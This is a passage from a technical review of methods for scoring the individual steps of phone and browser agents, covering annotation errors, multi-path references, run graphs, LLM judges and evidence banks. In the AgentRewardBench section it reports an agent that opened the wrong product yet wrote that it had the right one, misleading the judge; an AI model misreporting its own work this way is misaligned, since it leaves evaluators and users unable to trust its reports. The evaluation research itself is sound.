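Adding a few annotators doesn't reliably capture alternative routes. If one valid solution in ten takes a particular alternative route, three annotators who each record one solution have a 73% chance of all missing it (0.9³). It would take 29 annotators to have a 95% chance of recording it at least once.

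Successful runs are a better test of a list of required steps. If an agent completes the task without a listed step, as run C did without the filter and the sort, that step was not required. The evaluator first has to confirm that the agent did complete the task.

### Comparisons that hold up

A single precision or coverage score is hard to interpret when the reference has faults. A score of 80% could come from a perfect agent scored against wrong labels or a weaker agent scored against correct ones. Comparisons between agents are safer if every agent does the same tasks and the evaluator uses the same version of the reference and the same matching rules.

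Annotation faults that affect all agents equally shrink the gaps between their scores but don't change their ranking. If 20% of labels are wrong and no agent ever matches a wrong label, true precisions of 90% and 70% are measured as 72% and 56%.

Small gaps between agents' scores are unreliable because annotation faults rarely affect all agents equally. On the original AndroidControl, InfiGUI-R1 was 1.4 points ahead of Magma-R1, but after both corrections it was 4.6 points behind. Leung and colleagues built Magma-R1 themselves and trained it on 2,400 samples from the corrected data, so the new version may favour it. The gap of about 20 points between Qwen3-VL and GUI-R1-3B persisted after both corrections.

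A large gap between two agents can disappear if a rule suits one better than the other. On the original version, Qwen3-VL's clicks were right 78.3% of the time and Magma-R1's 58.2%. The box rule cut this 20-point lead to less than 3 points, and after the task corrections Magma-R1 was slightly ahead.

The history that an agent receives can also change the order. In ordinary offline evaluation, the agent sees the human's earlier actions as if they were its own. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, instead included the agent's own actions and reasoning wherever its choice had matched the recording. These are the average step scores for five of the models across five benchmarks:

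| Model | Human's history | Agent's own history where it matched |
|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.0% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 59.4% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 54.8% |

The best and worst of these five models keep their ranks, but the middle three, which were within a point of each other, change order. The scores that used the agents' own history also correlated more strongly with success in AndroidWorld, a live test in phone apps, but that comparison covered only six models, too few to measure the difference precisely.

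Even with cleaned labels, step scores don't reliably predict task success. On the 398 steps that Yang and colleagues kept, their own GUI-Libra-8B scored 64.3% and GPT-4o, paired with a small model that located click targets, scored 57.0%, but both completed 42.6% of tasks in AndroidWorld. GUI-Libra's training data included recordings from AndroidControl, so it may have learned the annotators' habits as well as how to use a phone.

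Evaluators can check whether a ranking depends on doubtful labels by scoring the agents twice, first counting every disputed step as wrong and then counting it as right. If one agent scores 70 to 80% and another 85 to 90%, the disputes don't affect their order, but if the second scores 75 to 85%, the ranges overlap and the order is uncertain. This check covers only the steps someone has questioned, so it can miss a valid route that nobody thought of.

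## References with many paths, and scoring without a reference

To avoid penalising an agent for a valid route that nobody recorded, evaluators can either add more routes to the reference or have a model judge the run without a reference.

### Several accepted actions per screen

Recording every valid route through an app soon becomes impractical, because each choice on one screen multiplies the routes that follow. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) keeps one recorded path for each phone task but lists several acceptable actions for each screen on it. If the agent proposes any action on the list, the evaluator marks it correct and shows the next screen of the recorded path. The agent's history then shows the recorded action, even if the agent proposed a different one. The agent fails the task if it proposes a single wrong action.

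The paths come from four existing datasets. Two LLMs proposed further actions for each screen, annotators added missing ones and removed wrong ones, and three annotators voted on each step. The result covers 508 tasks in 66 apps, with an average of 2.95 acceptable actions per screen. An agent that chose randomly among these acceptable actions would match a single recorded action only about a third of the time.

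To test the method, Im and colleagues used 105 tasks from AndroidWorld, which an agent can also attempt in live apps. Three people judged the live runs of an agent based on GPT-4.1. The table gives the success rate according to each method, with tasks grouped by the number of elements on their screens:

| Tasks | People, live runs | AndroidWorld's checks, live runs | One recorded action | Several accepted actions |
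|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32.3% | 30.6% | 16.2% | 34.0% |
| Up to 25 elements | 46.5% | 44.6% | 20.9% | 41.9% |
| 26 to 40 elements | 24.4% | 23.2% | 6.5% | 21.7% |
| More than 40 elements | 17.4% | 14.6% | 29.2% | 47.9% |

The study reports 94.7% agreement with human evaluators for the new method, 94.9% for AndroidWorld's checks and 50.2% for a single recorded action. These figures seem to compare only average success rates, since the new method's 34.0% is 5.3% higher than the human evaluators' 32.3%. Two methods could therefore agree perfectly by this measure while passing different tasks. The new method's errors partly cancel out, because it passes slightly too few tasks with simpler screens but almost three times as many as people do on the most crowded ones, a group of only 16 tasks.

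Im and colleagues attribute the excess to annotators' preference for short routes. An agent may start on a longer valid route, but the evaluator returns it to the short one at the next screen.

The method also can't measure step economy, as run C shows. C opens the cheapest blue lamp from the unfiltered results, an action the list could include. The next recorded screen is the same results filtered to blue, so C has to open the lamp again, and then once more after the results are sorted. It passes in five steps instead of three. Run A fails as soon as it opens the wrong lamp, so the method can't test recovery, as Im and colleagues acknowledge. It can't measure backtracking or loops either.

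Recording one path for each AndroidWorld task required 991 screens, far fewer than the roughly 6,533 the researchers estimate they would need to cover every valid route. AndroidWorld's live checks required about 150 lines of code per task.

### Merging runs into a graph

Instead of asking people for alternative routes, an evaluator can collect them from agents. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WebGraphEval*, combined 4,768 runs by six agents on WebArena's 812 browser tasks, or about six runs per task. They built a graph for each task in four stages:

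1. An LLM rewrites each action in a standard form. "Press Submit" and "clicked on the 'Submit' button" both become `click(text='Submit', element='button')`. People agreed with 91% of 411 conversions.
2. LLMs label each run as a success or failure and each action as necessary or unnecessary.
3. A program merges actions whose standard forms are at least 90% similar. It first compares actions at the same position in different runs, then actions at different positions.
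4. The program links consecutive actions and counts how often each link appears in successful and failed runs.

Similarity is 1 − d/m, where d is the number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other and m is the length of the longer text. This rule can cause both false merges and missed merges. `click(text='Add item 17', element='button')` differs from the same action for item 23 by 2 characters out of 43, a similarity of 0.95, so the program would merge buying the wrong lamp with buying the right one. Typing "desk lamp" and typing "blue desk lamp" into the search box differ by 5 characters out of 45, a similarity of 0.89, so the program would keep these two valid searches separate.

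The program merged very little. The runs contained 40,888 actions, and the graphs still had 40,431 nodes. Most of each graph therefore consists of separate routes that rarely meet, which limits what the counts can show about any one step.

The necessity rate, one of several scores computed from the graphs and labels, is the share of actions labelled necessary, which is a form of action precision. It was 76.7% overall, and people agreed with 78% of the labels they checked. That agreement is weak support for the labels, because if people also consider about 77% of actions necessary, a labeller that called every action necessary would agree with them almost as often.

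Step inflation is step economy measured against the shortest successful run on the same task. It averaged 2.14 overall but 0.60 on the most complex tasks. A successful run can't be shorter than the shortest success, so the 0.60 average probably includes failed runs or uses a reference that leaves out some very short successes.

Another score estimates how much each action contributes to success. A successful ending is worth +1 and a failed one −1, and the program passes these values backwards:

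V(v) = 0.9 · Σ p(v→u) · V(u)

Here p(v→u) is the share of runs leaving action v that continue to u. In the lamp example, runs A and B share their first three actions. After sorting, B stops and fails, while A opens the wrong lamp and eventually succeeds. Opening the wrong lamp gets a value of 0.9⁴, or 0.66, because the only run that did it succeeded. Sorting gets −0.15, because half of the runs that did it failed right after. With so few runs, the score can reward a mistake and penalise a sensible step.

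If a new run takes a valid route that no earlier run took, the program can add it as another branch. The agent then doesn't lose credit for taking a new route, but the statistics for that branch come from a single run. If the new route is also the shortest successful one so far, every other run's step inflation rises. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same pool of runs.

Six runs can miss valid routes, as a few human annotators can. *TraceGraph* (2026), a later graph method, pools about 20 runs per task from five models. Its stated limitations include too little data for detailed statistical conclusions and an action format that can miss differences in meaning, especially between searches.

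### Graphs an agent can move through

WebGraphEval analyses finished runs, while *ColorBench* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns recorded phone screens into an interface graph, like GraceBench's, that an agent can move through. When the agent clicks, the evaluator follows the matching edge and shows the next screen, so the agent can make a mistake, go back and try again without a real phone.

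The researchers collected screens in three ways. First, two models explored four popular Chinese apps, one listing the elements on each page and the other trying them. People then carried out longer tasks by several routes, saving a screenshot at each step. A model filled in the actions between screenshots. Finally, models attempted the tasks, and the researchers added branches for wrong clicks the models were likely to make.

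To merge the screens, an LLM described each screenshot and a program selected pairs with similar descriptions. A second check tested whether an action was needed to get from one screen to the other. A product page may look almost the same before and after "Add to cart", but the two screens must stay separate because the cart has changed. People corrected the results and added 50 screenshots to fill gaps. The finished graph has 1,989 screenshots and supports 175 tasks, whose best routes average just over 13 steps.

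Both kinds of merging error affect step-level scores. If the two versions of the lamp's page were merged into one node, the graph would no longer show whether the agent had added the lamp. If the list of lamps were split into two nodes, run A's backtracking ratio could fall from 1/7 to zero.

A missing route hurts an agent more here than in WebGraphEval. If nobody recorded the shop's menu, an agent that tries to find desk lamps through the menu has no next screen to go to, and it fails unless it finds a recorded route.

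Song and colleagues argue that a graph can cover most of what agents do, because the agents they tested tried an average of only 1.9 different actions per screen. That figure excludes actions available everywhere, such as going back. But they measured it inside the graph, where agents could reach only recorded screens. They also compared failed runs on real phones with failed runs in the graph, and published ten examples. The causes of failure were often similar, but examples chosen from failures can't show whether the success rates match.

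ColorBench measures key-step coverage by marking one milestone on the graph for each subtask and reporting the share that the agent reaches. GLM-4.5V reached 51.5% of milestones and Qwen3-VL-235B reached 46.1%, although GLM-4.5V completed slightly fewer tasks (28.6% against 30.9%).

The graph lets agents correct their mistakes, so it can also be used to test tools meant to help them do that. Adding a module that reflects on earlier actions raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's success rate from 17.1% to 25.1%, allowing it to complete 14 more tasks. GUI-OWL-32B completed only 5 more tasks with the module.

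### Asking a model about a whole run

An LLM judge doesn't need a recorded path, so it can accept a route nobody foresaw. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested twelve such judges on browser runs. Six experts had reviewed 1,302 runs by four models, noting for each whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress.

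Nine of the judges answered the question about repetition. In the table, precision and recall compare the runs a judge flagged with those the experts flagged. All the judges read the agent's actions and its written reasoning, and most also saw the final page as text or as a screenshot.

| Judge | Final page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | text | 82.8% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | text | 80.4% | 96.9% |
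| Qwen2.5-VL | text | 88.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | text | 78.6% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | screenshot | 92.3% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | not shown | 78.1% | 59.1% |

GPT-4o mini found the most repetition when it didn't see the final page. Repetition shows up in the list of actions, and the page may have distracted the model.

The experts found repetition in about 53% of the 1,106 test runs, judging by the published rates. A judge that flagged every run would therefore have a precision of 53%. GPT-4o did much better than that, but it still wrongly flagged about 26% of the runs without repetition. An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them:

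true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

If GPT-4o flagged 60% of a new set of runs, the corrected share would be about 48%. The correction works only if GPT-4o's error rates are the same on the new runs. The corrected figure is the share of runs that contain repetition, not the share of steps.

The judges were almost useless for detecting side effects. GPT-4o flagged 91.7% of the runs with side effects, but only 7.7% of the runs it flagged had any. About 6.5% of all runs had side effects, so flagging every run would have been nearly as precise.

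When judging whether a run had succeeded, none of the LLM judges reached 70% precision, so at least three in ten runs they accepted had failed. A common cause was that the judge relied on the agent's own account of what it had done. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column, but it opened one in the first row and wrote that it had the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. The benchmarks' rules were more precise (83.8%), but they accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs. One rule rejected a correct answer because the agent gave it in a full sentence.

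These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models probably do better. The human labels are also limited, because a second expert checked only one agent's WebArena runs and the reported 89.3% agreement is for success, not repetition.

### Judging single steps

Action precision and recovery scores require judging each step, which is harder than judging a whole run. Even the best judge in AgentProcessBench often failed to identify the first error in a run.

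More recent methods break the work into smaller questions. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes AgentScope, which runs a separate check for each type of failure, such as choosing a tool that doesn't suit the task, and gives each check only the relevant steps. A final judgement then uses the full run to choose one root cause from the failures found. *TrajAudit* (2026) locates the earliest decisive error in coding runs. On 102 human-labelled runs, it improved accuracy at identifying the exact step by up to 21.6% over the strongest earlier method.

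False alarms matter most when an agent acts on them. Im and colleagues had GPT-4.1 review each proposed action before the agent took it. Only 53% of the actions GPT-4.1 flagged were wrong. The agent corrected 80 mistakes but replaced 127 correct actions with wrong ones, so the review lowered its success rate.

### Checking steps against collected evidence

A long log makes it hard for a judge to keep track of what the agent knew at each point. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, address this for tool-calling agents with a method called TRACE. (A separate framework for research agents, *TRACE* (2026), has the same name.) After each call, a program adds the tool, its input and its output to an "evidence bank". An LLM then uses the bank to compute three scores:

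- **Efficiency** is |E_min| / |E|, where E is all the evidence and E_min is the smallest part of it that is enough to derive the final answer.
- **Hallucination** is the share of steps whose reasoning relies on something that the earlier evidence doesn't support.
- **Adaptivity** is the share of tool failures after which the agent acknowledges the problem and tries a sensible alternative.

Suppose a user asks which blue desk lamp is cheapest. The agent searches, checks the prices of items 17 and 23, checks item 17 again and reads some reviews. Only the search and one check of each price are necessary, so its efficiency is 3/5. An agent that made just those three calls would score 3/3, even if the search tool could have sorted the lamps by price and answered the question in one call, because TRACE only counts unnecessary calls among those the agent made.

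Kim and colleagues tested TRACE on runs with known flaws. They started with correct runs, had GPT-4o rearrange independent steps, and inserted unnecessary calls, unsupported claims and tool failures. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, accuracy on unnecessary steps was 94.2% with the evidence bank and 81.5% when the judge read the whole log. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the figures were 70.5% and 55.7%. The bank made much less difference to GPT-4.1's accuracy on hallucination (95.4% with it, 94.4% without), and accuracy on adaptivity was slightly lower with the bank.

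These figures probably overstate how well the method works on ordinary runs. An inserted step is easier to spot than a subtle detour, and most steps have no flaw. In a five-step run with one unnecessary call, a judge that flagged nothing would be right on 80% of steps.

The scores also depend on the judge. When Kim and colleagues applied TRACE to real agents, Llama-3.3-70B's efficiency was 87.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 70.6% with o3-mini. That gap is larger than many differences between agents, so comparing agents requires using the same judge for all of them.

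Some of the definitions are debatable too. TRACE counts a fact as a hallucination if no tool supplied it, even when the agent remembers it correctly. In one example, GPT-4.1 had already found the name of a café but made another tool call to check it, which lowered its efficiency score. Penalising such a check is reasonable for a trivial question but not for a bank transfer.

TRACE measures efficiency mainly on runs with a correct answer, so someone still has to check the answers. The method suits tasks that end in an answer better than tasks that change something, because an action such as adding a lamp to a cart isn't evidence for a conclusion.

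### Scoring an agent's habits

*AgentDiagnose* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM to rate browser runs against written criteria. Four of the five scores cover the agent's behavior: backtracking and exploration, breaking a task into parts, reading pages correctly, and checking its own work. The fifth rates how clear the task is.

A high backtracking score means that the agent explored alternatives well, whereas a high backtracking ratio means only that it retraced many steps. In one case that AgentDiagnose treats as good exploration, an agent looking for the best exercise bike seat went back to try another search because the page didn't have enough information.

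Ou and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 30 runs and found an average correlation of 0.57. The correlation was highest for breaking down tasks (0.78) and lowest for backtracking and exploration (0.39). With only 30 runs, the true correlation for backtracking and exploration could plausibly be from about 0.03 to 0.66, so that score isn't reliable enough to rank individual runs.

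The ratings may still help select training data. A small model trained on the 6,000 highest-rated of 46,000 examples completed 8.7% of WebArena's 812 tasks, compared with 7.8% for a copy trained on all 46,000, a difference of about eight tasks. No copy was trained on 6,000 random examples, so we can't tell whether the ratings caused the gain.

### Fixed and live environments

| Approach | Who decides which steps are right | Work per task | New valid routes | Typical error |
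|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted actions (MobiBench) | annotators, with suggestions from models | one recorded path, with three votes per screen | accepted only if each action is listed | returns the agent to an easier path |
| Merged runs (WebGraphEval) | a model and the outcomes of other runs | about six runs, with a label for every action | added as a branch with little data | credits or blames a step for the final result |
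| Screen graph (ColorBench) | people who choose routes and milestones | several recorded routes and manual checks | blocked if a screen or action is missing | merges different screens or separates equal ones |
| LLM judge (AgentRewardBench) | a model | usually one model call per run | can be accepted | believes the agent's account |
| Evidence bank (TRACE) | a model, using tool outputs | about one model call per step | can be accepted | treats a careful check as waste |
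| Habit ratings (AgentDiagnose) | a model, using written criteria | model ratings of each run | no route needed | disagrees with people about backtracking |

In a fixed test environment, building a reference is worth the work because evaluators can reuse it for every later agent. A list of accepted actions is enough to compare how well agents choose the next action. Testing recovery requires a graph like ColorBench's or software that the evaluator controls. An evaluator who can read the software's internal state, as on WebStep's purpose-built websites, doesn't have to guess from screenshots whether two states are the same.

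On a live website, a detailed reference can go out of date before it has been used enough to justify the work of making it. An LLM judge or evidence bank is more practical, provided that people label a sample of steps to measure its errors and repeat the check when the judge or the website changes. The judge should see the screen before and after each action so it doesn't have to rely on what the agent wrote. WebGraphEval's method can also use logs from live sites, but runs from before and after a redesign belong in separate graphs.

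On a live site, a program can still exactly count repeated tool calls and visits to the same address, so the model only has to judge whether each return was reasonable.
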